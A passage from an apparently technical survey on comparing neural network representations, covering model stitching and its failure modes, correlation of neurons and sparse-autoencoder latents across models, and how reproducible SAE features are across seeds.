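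Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence of hacking. For each layer of the receiver, they trained a detector to distinguish the layer's normal activations from unusual ones. In most cases, the detector completely separated the output of a task-trained stitch from normal activations, even though the stitched network was nearly as accurate as the original. This happened even with some stitches that joined a layer to itself. Those stitches started as the identity map, which changes nothing, and training moved them away from it.

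They also ran the layer-matching test that had made CKA popular, both between networks trained from different seeds and within a single network, where each layer's best match should be itself. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer.

| Score | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other seed, ResNet | Other seed, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
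| Task-loss matching, accuracy | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Direct matching, remaining distance | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

Task-loss matching usually rated a transformer layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. This may be partly because so many pairs reached excellent accuracy that tiny differences decided the ranking. Even so, a score that rates nearly every pair as excellent is of little use for finding which layers correspond.

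### Colours, noise and birdsong

A stitch can succeed even when the two networks have learned nothing in common. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed this using images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained one network to identify the digit regardless of background colour, and another to identify the colour regardless of the digit. They then trained a stitch from the colour network to the digit network on images in which each digit had its own background colour. At every layer they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

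The colour network might have kept some information about shapes, so Smith and colleagues removed the shapes. They trained a sender on plain coloured pictures and stitched it into a network trained on grey digits, with one colour standing for each digit. The stitched network was 100% accurate on the coloured pictures, compared with 99% for the original network on digits. Stitching also worked without a sender, when they generated ten random vectors, made 6,000 noisy copies of each, and trained a stitch to pass these to the digit network as if they were activations.

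Larger networks gave similar results. Smith and colleagues stitched clustered noise into an ImageNet classifier at six positions. Accuracy was below 5% at the first two positions and 97% to 100% at the other four, compared with 76% for the classifier on real photographs. They also joined the front of an ImageNet network, restricted to ten classes of photographs, to the back of a network trained to recognise birdsong from pictures of the sound. At the last position, accuracy was 88%, compared with 78% for the birdsong network on its own task.

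A little algebra explains these successes. Suppose that the sender's activations form ten tight clusters with centres m₁ to m₁₀, and that the receiver gives answer c whenever it receives the activations t_c. If the ten centres are linearly independent, as random vectors in a wide layer almost always are, there is a matrix S with

S m_c = t_c for every class c.

The matrix exists regardless of what the clusters mean or which class each cluster is matched with. Smith and colleagues confirmed the second point by stitching a digit network to itself with shifted labels, so that every 7 counted as an 8, every 8 as a 9, and so on. The stitch could learn these labels, especially in later layers. Accuracy fell when they added enough noise to make the clusters overlap.

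Hacking, layer mismatches and these successes all occur because the stitch can solve the task instead of translating between the networks. In some of the experiments, Smith and colleagues deliberately trained the stitch on a task that the receiver had never learned, which goes beyond what Bansal and colleagues did. But the first colour experiment followed the usual procedure, and it resembles a realistic case in which one model relies on the intended evidence and another on a shortcut that gives the same answers in training.

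Smith and colleagues also challenge the idea that a sender that improves the receiver must have a better representation. The colour network improved the digit network, but at some layers the digit network also improved the colour network, and they can't both have the better representation. Even stitching the digit network to itself raised its accuracy. This weakens the argument that more data and greater width lead to better representations, although it doesn't rule out that Bansal and colleagues' wider networks had better ones.

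### Direct matching as a remedy

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching because it doesn't reward the stitch for reaching a right answer through abnormal activations. In their experiments, whenever a directly matched stitch gave high accuracy, the detectors also rated its output as normal. They then repeated Ding and colleagues' check of whether similarity tracks probe accuracy, using two tests. The first removed principal components from a layer, and the second compared layers across seeds. Over six combinations of network and dataset, the rank correlations for direct matching were 0.86 to 0.92 in the first test and 0.89 to 0.98 in the second. CKA did about as well in the second test but was less consistent in the first, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.90.

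Direct matching also has weaknesses. In the table above, the accuracy of directly matched transformers identified the corresponding layer only 11.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. The loss also weights directions by their variance, as CKA does, so the remaining distance can be small even when there is an important error. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* when they stitched DINOv2, trained on pictures alone, and SigLIP 2, trained on pictures with text. The stitched activations were very close to the receiver's at the stitch but much further away at the last layer, especially when the stitch was near the input. To address this, they trained the stitch to match the receiver's final activations instead.

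Their results also show that a failed stitch doesn't prove that two networks are incompatible. When they stitched DINOv2 into SigLIP 2 at the second of 24 layers and trained the stitch on a satellite-image task, accuracy was 25%. Accuracy was 52% when they trained the stitch to match the final activations before training it on the task. Balogh and Jelasity had suggested that task-loss matching can still provide suitable evidence that two layers are not similar, but this holds only if better training wouldn't make the stitch work.

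Language models have mostly undergone direct matching. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between the residual streams of a smaller and a larger model from the same family. Their main aim was to transfer sparse autoencoders from the smaller model to the larger one, which makes training them there cheaper, though the maps can also carry probes and steering vectors. To test the maps, Chen and colleagues measured the average loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better:

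| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues say these losses are close to those of the original models and support a weak form of universality. That is fair for GPT-2, where the smaller model's front gave almost the same loss in the larger model as in its own. It is generous for Gemma, where the loss rose from 2.36 to 3.28, which means the geometric mean probability given to the correct next token fell from about 9% to 4%. The larger model's front also made the smaller model worse in all three pairs, unlike with the wide image classifiers. This is partly because direct matching is designed to reproduce the receiver's own activations,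 not to improve on them.

The smaller model's narrower residual stream explains only part of the increase in loss. When Chen and colleagues mapped the larger Gemma model's activations into the smaller model's space and back, the loss rose only to 2.66. The rest of the increase to 3.28 must come from what the smaller model computes or from how well an affine map can translate it.

Two versions of the same model may not need a trained stitching layer. *Represented but misread* (2026) combines the lower layers of a language model before post-training with the upper layers of the same model afterwards, and vice versa. Every such combination produced fluent text, for both the Apertus and the OLMo 2 models. No layer was trained to join the two parts, so none could have learned to solve the task there. But according to the study, if a difference between the versions carries over with a checkpoint's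 early layers, this doesn't show that those layers compute it.

### Checking what the sender ignores

Even a directly matched stitch can exploit a shortcut if the training data contain one. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, therefore compare what the two networks ignore as well as what they detect. For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations at the stitch almost match those for x. The resulting image, x′, can be very different from x. They then train the stitch on x′, with the receiver's own response to x′ as the target, and test the stitched network on ordinary images.

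The coloured digits show why this helps. A sender that encodes only colour has nearly the same activations for a red 0 and a red 7. A receiver that encodes the digit responds to them differently, so the stitch has conflicting targets for nearly the same input and can't learn to map red to 0. If both networks ignore the same features, the receiver responds to x and x′ in much the same way, and the stitch can learn a correct translation. The method has no effect on a stitch trained on the correct labels, because x and x′ have the same label.

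Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into one CIFAR-10 classifier, the receiver: the classifier itself, a network trained from another seed, a network trained mostly without labels, and a network that relied on a coloured pixel added to each image to reveal its class. They measured how closely the stitched network's predictions agreed with the receiver's. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement in the deep layers for all four senders, even with direct matching. With the new method, agreement fell more steeply the more the sender's training differed from the receiver's, and it quickly reached chance level for the pixel network.

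The researchers also tested shortcuts that were absent from both networks' training data, by adding the coloured pixels only when they trained the stitch. They then compared agreement on images with the right pixels and images with pixels swapped between classes. Ordinary stitches relied on the pixels whichever loss the researchers used, but the new method mostly removed this reliance. The main results also held for other architectures, including vision transformers.

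Using this method, Athanasiadis and colleagues found clear differences between ordinary networks and robust ones, which researchers train to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images. The differences appeared even on unaltered images, and pairs of robust networks were more similar than any other pairing. This changed the conclusion of Balogh and Jelasity, who had reported in 2023 that robust and ordinary networks were functionally similar.

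A low score on this test is harder to interpret than a high one. Ordinary networks often differ in how they respond to artificial images, so two networks might agree on every natural photograph and still score low. That difference matters only if someone will give the networks such inputs. Athanasiadis and colleagues note that they have no independent standard of functional similarity to check their scores against, and they tested only image classifiers.

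### Controls for a convincing test

These failures suggest several controls, which catch different problems:

1. Replace the sender with an untrained network. If the stitch still works, it is too powerful. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests the same comparison as a measure of unwanted learning by the stitch. But the small ResNets passed this test and still gave misleading results, because an untrained network doesn't sort its inputs by class. Clustered noise is a harder test, since it separates the classes perfectly and contains nothing else.
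2. Shuffle the labels, so that every 7 counts as an 8, for instance, and train the stitch again. If it does as well as before, it can attach any cluster to any class. Direct matching uses no labels, but a researcher can instead pair the sender's activations for one picture of a cat with the receiver's activations for another. A stitch that works equally well after this change conveys only the class.
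3. Stitch mismatched layers. Corresponding layers should do clearly better than distant ones, and no layer should be a better substitute for a layer than that layer itself.
4. Insert the same stitch into the sender alone and into the receiver alone, to see how much the extra layer contributes. Mai and colleagues did this at layer 22 on the satellite images and got 69.9% for DINOv2 and 68.9% for SigLIP 2, compared with 71.8% for DINOv2 stitched into SigLIP 2.
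5. Test the stitched network off its training distribution, on inputs where the possible cues disagree, such as digits with the wrong colours. Its individual answers should match the receiver's, including the receiver's mistakes, because equal accuracy can hide different errors.

Training the stitch on unrelated data also helps, because the stitch then can't learn the task itself. Mai and colleagues trained one on 1.1 million unlabeled general images, then trained a linear classifier on the stitched network's final activations for the satellite images. Accuracy was 53.8%, almost the same as with a stitch trained on satellite images (54.7%), so the stitch must have translated something more general than the satellite task between the two models.

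### What a successful stitch shows

The first of the four claims about universality was that a linear readout can extract the same information from both representations. Success with task-loss matching supports only a small part of this claim. It shows that the sender's activations contain information about one set of labels, or about something correlated with those labels in the test data. The stitch and all the receiver's later layers extract this information, and together they are far from linear. A linear probe for the labels would be a more direct test.

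Direct matching gives much better evidence for shared information. If a linear stitch S maps the sender's activations R almost exactly onto the receiver's activations R′ (R′ ≈ RS), then any linear readout w of the receiver becomes the readout Sw of the sender. One stitch therefore transfers the readouts for every property that doesn't depend on the small part the stitch fails to reproduce. A second stitch in the opposite direction would show that the receiver has everything the sender has. Both stitches have to work on new inputs, because a stitch from a layer with more neurons than there are training inputs can usually match the other layer's activations on those inputs exactly.

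Stitching alone is not enough to establish the fourth claim, shared use. It does show that the receiver can use the sender's activations to produce behaviour, which no score based on activations alone can show. But the stitched network leaves out the sender's later layers, so the experiment doesn't show how the sender uses those activations. Stitching in both directions tests each network's later layers on the other's activations, but it still transfers a whole layer at once. Two networks could therefore pass in both directions even if one relies heavily on a feature that the other represents but hardly uses.

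## Correlating individual neurons and features

Stitching and the similarity scores compare whole layers, so they can't show whether a particular feature in one network has a counterpart in another. The most direct test is whether two units, one from each network, are active on the same inputs. Researchers first tried this with neurons, few of which matched, and later with the latents of sparse autoencoders, which match much better. However, the best-matched latents tend to be those that respond to a single word.

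### Best matches and one-to-one matches

The researcher runs the same text through both models and records every unit's activation on every token, which gives each unit a long list of numbers. Let v_i be the list for unit i in the first model, with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i, and let v′_j, μ′_j and σ′_j be the same for unit j in the second. The maximum pairwise correlation of unit i is

ρ_i = max over j of E[(v_i − μ_i)(v′_j − μ′_j)] / (σ_i σ′_j),

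where E is the average over tokens. The fraction is the ordinary Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two units rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 when they are unrelated. Multiplying a unit's activations by a positive number doesn't change it, but rotating the layer does.

Several units can share the same best match, whereas a one-to-one assignment gives every unit a different partner and maximizes the total correlation across pairs. Suppose model A has three near-copies of a comma detector and one detector for years, while model B has one comma detector and three units unlike anything in A. Three of A's four units have a good match in B, but only one of B's units has a good match in A. A one-to-one assignment contains one good pair whichever model comes first. Best matches can therefore show whether a given unit has a counterpart, but their average correlation depends on which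 model the search starts from.

### Few neurons have counterparts

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers based on AlexNet from different seeds and compared units in the same layer across networks. Some pairs matched almost perfectly, but 17% of the units in the first layer had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers before falling to 75% in the fifth.

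When a unit's one-to-one partner was not its best match, it was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six filters to represent human faces and another only five, leaving the sixth filter with an almost unrelated partner. They then predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units predicted each target almost as well as an unrestricted sum (an error of 0.392 versus 0.372). In deeper layers, even the unrestricted prediction was poor, for reasons they did not fully understand.

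They concluded that small groups of units in different networks span the same subspaces, although the individual units within each group differ. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) develops a theory of such group matches. Two networks are very similar at the level of neurons if many of their neurons match one to one, but they differ at least in their details if only large groups match.

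For language models, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared the MLP neurons of five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. They also computed each neuron's best match in a version of the other model whose layers they had multiplied by a random matrix, which is roughly a rotation. A neuron's excess correlation is

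average over the other models of (best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a rotated one).

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. By this standard, 4.16% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 small, 1.23% in GPT-2 medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160M.

The rotated baseline measures how well a neuron would match if the other model's neurons were arbitrary directions. This differs from chance, because rotation keeps the tokens paired and preserves nearly everything in the layer. As in the earlier example of a rotated layer, a neuron that doesn't beat this baseline may still perfectly match a direction in the other model. The low percentages therefore show that models share few neurons, but they don't measure how many features the models share.

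The percentages also depend on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues say no particular value is principled. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) counted universal neurons in GPT-2 small models three quarters of the way through training. They found that 11.3% of neurons were universal with a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6.

The neurons that passed usually had a clear interpretation. The most common kind responded to one word or part of a word. Others responded to a letter of the alphabet, the previous token, the position in the text, or a topic such as places in Japan.

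### Latents in a transformer and a Mamba model

Latents agree much more than neurons do, even between models of different designs. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, with a 24-layer Mamba model of similar size. Instead of attention, each Mamba layer uses a running state that it updates at every token. Both models use the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and learned from the same collection of text.

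The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every layer of each model, then recorded all the latents over a million tokens. They looked for each Pythia latent's best match in all 24 Mamba layers, so each had 589,824 candidates. The table gives the average best correlation, along with several comparisons:

| Units compared | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Latents of Pythia and Mamba | 0.681 |
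| Latents of two Pythia models with different seeds | 0.725 |
| Latents of two SAEs trained on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| Pythia latents and a random SAE | below 0.2 |
| Neurons of Pythia and Mamba | 0.291 |
| Neurons, random baseline | 0.078 |

More than 55% of the Pythia latents had a match above 0.7, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. Fewer than 15% of the neurons had a match above 0.4. Matching latents usually lay at about the same relative depth. For instance, a latent in Pythia's layer 4 would most likely match one around Mamba's layer 8.

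Even two SAEs trained on the same model had an average best correlation of only 0.806. The average for Mamba was only 0.044 lower than for a second Pythia model. For more than 60% of latents, the best correlation in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best in the second Pythia model. Mamba has a slight advantage here, since its 24 layers offer twice as many candidates as Pythia's 12. The Pythia–Mamba average was 0.643 with another type of SAE and 0.792 with models of 2.8 billion parameters.

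The average also depended on the direction of the search. It was 0.74 from Mamba to Pythia and 0.68 from Pythia to Mamba, a difference Wang and colleagues attribute to Mamba's larger share of layers with simple features. The gap was wider between Mamba and RWKV, a hybrid of a transformer and a recurrent network. The average was 0.71 from Mamba to RWKV and 0.55 from RWKV to Mamba.

To find out why some latents matched poorly, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate latents for complexity and consistency, based on the ten text samples that activated each one most. Nearly perfect matches were mostly simple latents that fired on one token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. More complex latents tended to have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The researchers attribute these lower correlations to pairs of latents that share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. Latents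 with no match above 0.2 mostly had no recognisable meaning, and may be noise from training the SAE or the model.

If this account is right, a low correlation is very hard to interpret. A value of 0.4 could come from two features that respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples, or from two unrelated features whose activations happen to overlap. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which prevented them from identifying any feature as specific to one architecture.

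### Matches by luck

Searching for the best match raises scores by chance, as searching over layer pairs does. Suppose that a latent fires on 10 of a million tokens, always with the same strength, and that the other model has 24,576 latents that each fire on 10 tokens chosen at random. The expected number of tokens it shares with any one candidate is

10 × 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.0001.

Across 24,576 candidates, this means about 2.5 will share one token with the latent by chance. When two latents each fire on n tokens out of a very large number and share s of them, their correlation is close to s/n, so the best match will usually have a correlation of about 0.1. Searching all 24 Mamba layers would give about 59 such candidates, but the best correlation would still almost always be 0.1, because sharing two tokens is much less likely.

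Uneven activations can produce much higher scores by chance. Suppose each latent activates at 10 on one token and at 1 on nine others. If two latents overlap only on the token where both are strongest, their correlation is 100/109, or 0.92. With 589,824 such candidates, the chance that at least one is strongest on the same token as a given latent is about 45%.

Wang and colleagues' random SAE had as many latents as the real one and kept only the most active ones on each token, to match the real SAE's sparsity. The comparison shows that chance can't explain the overall average of 0.681. But the chance level for a particular latent depends on how often and how unevenly it fires, so estimating it requires a separate permutation null for each latent.

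### Matches on the same word

Shuffling across all tokens is still too lenient, because two latents can match well just by responding to the same word. Suppose a word occurs 1,000 times in a million tokens. A latent in one model fires on 700 of these occurrences, and a latent in the other model fires on an independently chosen 700. They will share about 490, so their correlation is about 490/700, or 0.7. That is far above what shuffling across all tokens would produce, even though the latents have only the word in common.

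One of Wang and colleagues' own examples is in this range. A Pythia latent that fires on "in" when it indicates a place had a correlation of 0.68 with a Mamba latent that fires on "in" when it indicates a time or a place. Both latents may well fire on "in" in similar contexts, but the correlation alone can't show that.

A stricter baseline shuffles a latent's activations only among occurrences of the same token. This preserves the latent's response to the token but removes its dependence on context. In the example with 1,000 occurrences, the correlation after shuffling would still be about 0.7, so the match would not exceed the baseline. For units that respond to the previous token, like some GPT-2 neurons, the shuffle would also have to keep that token fixed.

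A latent that fires equally on every occurrence of a word would also get no credit, even if its counterpart did the same. The two models do share that feature, but even untrained transformers represent different words differently, so the match is poor evidence that training made the models alike. In the Pythia and Mamba results, the latents with the highest correlations were mostly of this kind. Computing the excess over the same-word baseline would show how similarly the latents respond to context.

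### Split features and rare inputs

A feature can also be present in both models without any two latents matching well. Suppose one latent fires on 100 tokens about Canada, while the other model has four latents that each fire on a different 25 of them. The correlation between the single latent and each of the four is

25 / √(100 × 25) = 0.5.

With ten equal parts, the correlation would be 0.32. In both cases, the sum of the smaller latents matches the larger one perfectly. Li and colleagues' method of predicting a unit from a few others would find this relationship, but a search for the single best partner would miss it.

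The opposite error, matching two latents that differ on the inputs that matter most, is more dangerous for an auditor. Suppose two latents fire on the same 1,000 tokens of ordinary text, and one also fires on 10 tokens of an unusual phrase that triggers harmful behaviour. Their correlation is √(1,000/1,010), or 0.995. If the phrase is missing from the sample, the correlation is 1.

Something similar may happen within a single model. Gurnee and colleagues found many universal neurons that seemed to duplicate one another, including 105 that responded to the marker at the beginning of a text. Very few had nearly identical weights. One explanation they consider is that these neurons respond to the same common features but to different sets of rarer ones.

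Comparing rare features also requires more text than most comparisons use. A latent that fires once in ten million tokens will probably not fire in a sample of one million, which leaves its correlation with any other latent undefined. Wang and colleagues add that SAEs may miss rare features altogether, and that these could be the ones that differ between models.

The method also requires both models to split the text into the same tokens. Pythia and Mamba do, but models from different developers often don't, and Gurnee and colleagues name this as an obstacle to comparing model families. Averaging activations over whole words or sentences would make the inputs correspond again, but would lose the exact place where a unit fired. The problem is greater for *Extended Abstract for "Linguistic Universals"* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025), which proposes to correlate latents between models that were each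 trained on a different language.

### Dimensions shared by 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, avoided several of these problems by using one-to-one matching and a chance correction. They gave 22,248 photographs of objects to 162 vision models and computed how similarly each model represented each pair of photographs. They then reduced each model's similarities to 50 dimensions. Each dimension assigns every photograph a weight of zero or more, and might give high weights to animals and low weights to everything else.

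For every pair of models, the researchers matched the 50 dimensions of one to the 50 of the other in the way that maximised total agreement. They measured agreement by the squared cosine between two dimensions' lists of weights, corrected with a permutation null. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models.

Over all 8,100 dimensions, universality ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeating the reduction on the same model gave a median agreement of 0.84, so even the most universal dimension scored well below what identical models would reach. These scores are not comparable with the higher ones for Pythia and Mamba, because they are squared, which turns a cosine of 0.7 into 0.49, and because each is an average over 161 models instead of a comparison with one.

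Human raters found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions mainly grouped photographs by the kind of object they showed. Neither a model's accuracy nor its size predicted how universal its dimensions were. Among models trained on the same task and data, architecture had no statistically significant effect.

As with Pythia and Mamba, the units without counterparts were mostly the ones people couldn't interpret. But when Mahner and colleagues removed a dimension and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the model's similarities, the loss had almost no relation to how universal the dimension was (a median rank correlation of 0.08 within models). Unshared dimensions therefore make up a substantial part of the representation in these vision models, so it is risky to dismiss unmatched SAE latents as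 noise.

The choice of photographs limits the result because they showed everyday objects, with 12 pictures for each of 1,854 categories, and properties that vary little across such a set have little influence on the similarities. The ranking of models by universality stayed largely the same with photographs of objects in cluttered scenes (rank correlation 0.81). Mahner and colleagues have not tested images with little relevance to people, and they note that their method can't recover features in superposition.

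### From matched units to shared use

A high correlation is good evidence that two models share a particular feature if it clearly exceeds the same-word baseline and is measured over many firings in varied text. Searching for matches in both directions also helps, because two latents that are each other's best match are less likely to be a broad feature and one of its fragments. Such a match supports the third claim about universality for that one feature. A high average over all latents supports it only for the common, simple features that dominate the average.

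The fourth claim, shared use, needs different evidence, because a unit can have a perfect match in another model even if later layers do not use it.

Nandan and colleagues tested whether universal neurons matter by setting their outputs to zero. This changed GPT-2's predictions substantially, with by far the largest effect in the first layer, while removing all the other neurons changed them very little. The second result would mean that about 94% of GPT-2's MLP neurons contribute very little to its predictions, which is surprising enough that it should be replicated. Even if it holds, it shows only that the matched neurons are important in each model, and a neuron and its partner could still have different effects.

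Gurnee and colleagues examined neurons' effects more directly, using the weights that connect them to the model's output. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that raise the probability of particular words became more common after the middle layers, and neurons that lower it took over at the very end. The models therefore divide this work between layers in a similar way, but the analysis compares whole populations of neurons rather than matched pairs.

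Wang and colleagues studied how Pythia-style transformers and Mamba continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting B after A when "A B" occurred earlier in the text. They replaced parts of Mamba's computation with values from an altered text and found that Mamba uses much the same method as a transformer. It combines each token with the one before it, stores the result and looks it up when the first token appears again. But Mamba stores the information about B one token later, at the position after B. If two latents had the same function but one fired a token later, their token-by-token correlation could be close to zero.

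None of these studies suppressed both members of a matched pair, each in its own model, and compared how the two models' outputs changed. That experiment would test, for each pair, whether the two models use the matched feature in the same way.

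## Matching sparse autoencoder features across seeds and models

When researchers compare the latents of two models, they also compare two sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and either the models or the SAEs could cause a mismatch. To see how much the SAEs contribute, researchers train two SAEs on the same activations from one model and change only the SAE seed. The resulting dictionaries often differ a great deal, and some share fewer than half of their latents. A mismatch between two models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often latents match between SAEs trained on the same model.

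### Matching decoder directions

Two SAEs trained on the same layer have decoder directions in the same activation space, so we can compare their latents without running any text through the model. Let d_i be the decoder direction of latent i in the first SAE and d′_j that of latent j in the second, both scaled to length 1. Their cosine similarity is the dot product d_i · d′_j, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

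The order of the latents is arbitrary, so each latent needs a partner. As with correlations, researchers either take each latent's best match or look for a one-to-one assignment π. The Hungarian algorithm efficiently finds the assignment with the largest total

Σᵢ d_i · d′_π(i).

Suppose latent 1 in the first SAE has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with latent A in the second and 0.8 with latent B, while latent 2 in the first has 0.85 with A and 0.1 with B. A is the nearest latent to both 1 and 2. The Hungarian algorithm pairs 1 with B and 2 with A because their similarities total 1.65, compared with 1.0 for the other assignment.

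Researchers usually count a latent as shared if its cosine with its partner is at least 0.7. A cosine this high almost never occurs by chance. In 512 dimensions, the closest of 8,192 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.17 with a given direction. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, confirmed this by randomly rotating one of two trained dictionaries and finding that no latent then reached 0.7.

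Two latents that pass the 0.7 threshold can still point in quite different directions, since a cosine of 0.7 means an angle of about 46 degrees. If a and b are perpendicular unit vectors, then (a + b)/√2 has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them. A latent that merges two features can therefore count as a match for either one.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter rule that includes the encoder, because a latent's encoder direction determines which activations switch it on. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

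The choice between nearest partners and one-to-one assignment matters less. Paulo and Belrose matched essentially the same share of latents either way. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared several kinds of dictionary on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and found that they rank the same by seed consistency whether latents are matched by decoder cosines or by the images on which they are active.

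### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, and SAEs from two seeds shared only 30% of their latents. SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on an MLP block of Pythia-160M shared 42%. The cosine similarities between paired latents had two peaks, one for latents with close counterparts and one for "orphans", Paulo and Belrose's term for latents whose partners were more or less unrelated.

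Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on the same Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve for this share levelled off above zero, so some latents might remain unmatched however many SAEs are trained.

Some orphans have clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the two had an average cosine similarity of only 0.10. An auditor who trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no feature for these country names.

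Matching results depend heavily on the type of SAE. TopK SAEs keep only the k most active latents on each token, while the older ReLU SAEs use a penalty to keep activity low. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared these types in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using one layer of GPT-2 and 16,384 latents in each SAE. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs. For each latent in one of them, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. They call a latent stable if this share is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%.

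| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

The ReLU SAEs were the most reproducible, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. These percentages aren't comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, whose rule also required the encoders to match. The share of unstable TopK latents fell with more training at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

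All these figures may somewhat overstate how well latents match, because the SAEs in each study saw the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think makes matching easier. A shared seed may help even more. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind researchers that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect this is why another group could match Gemma Scope latents between neighbouring layers.

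### Smaller dictionaries match better

Match rates are higher when the dictionary is small. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with only 15 latents on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They averaged the activations over each sentence so that each latent would describe a kind of reasoning step. Across five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 latents (93.3%) had a match with cosine similarity above 0.7, and the mean cosine similarity was 0.886.

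Dictionary size helps explain the contrast with the 30% for Llama. Fifteen latents can describe only the broadest differences between sentences, while 131,000 latents have to divide activation space much more finely, and there are many ways to do so. Venhoff and colleagues' result supports their list of reasoning steps, but it doesn't show that a detailed dictionary would be reproducible.

A penalty on the SAE's weights can have a similar effect. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added one to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Among latents still in use after training, the share that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%.

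But the penalty also disabled about 90% of the latents. In one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 remained. Of these, 35%, or about 600, were shared, compared with fewer than 330 without the penalty, so the number of shared latents rose much less than the percentage shared. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train an unpenalised SAE of that size to check. The remaining latents were better for steering, with a success rate of 13.0% instead of 6.3%.

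Fewer than 10% of the latents in their unpenalised SAEs had a decoder match above 0.7 in another seed. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with half as many latents on the same layer, the third of Pythia-70M, and 64% of those latents had such a match in both other seeds. The difference must come from the SAEs and their training, since the model and layer were the same. When Lim and colleagues raised k from 64 to 256, the share of latents with a match in both other seeds fell from 64% to 3%, partly because most latents stopped firing.

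In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to reproduce GPT-2's output probabilities instead of its activations. The resulting features were more useful for explaining the model's performance, but they were not robust across seeds.

### What unstable latents represent

Unstable latents contribute less to the model's output on ordinary text than stable ones do. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of latents from the reconstructed activations and ran the rest of GPT-2 on the result. Because unstable latents fire less often, the researchers removed four times as many of them as of stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still made next-token predictions only slightly worse, while removing the stable ones worsened them much more.

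Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned a "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. Descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related meanings.

An auditor still shouldn't dismiss unstable latents, because an average over ordinary text would hardly register a latent for a rare trigger phrase.

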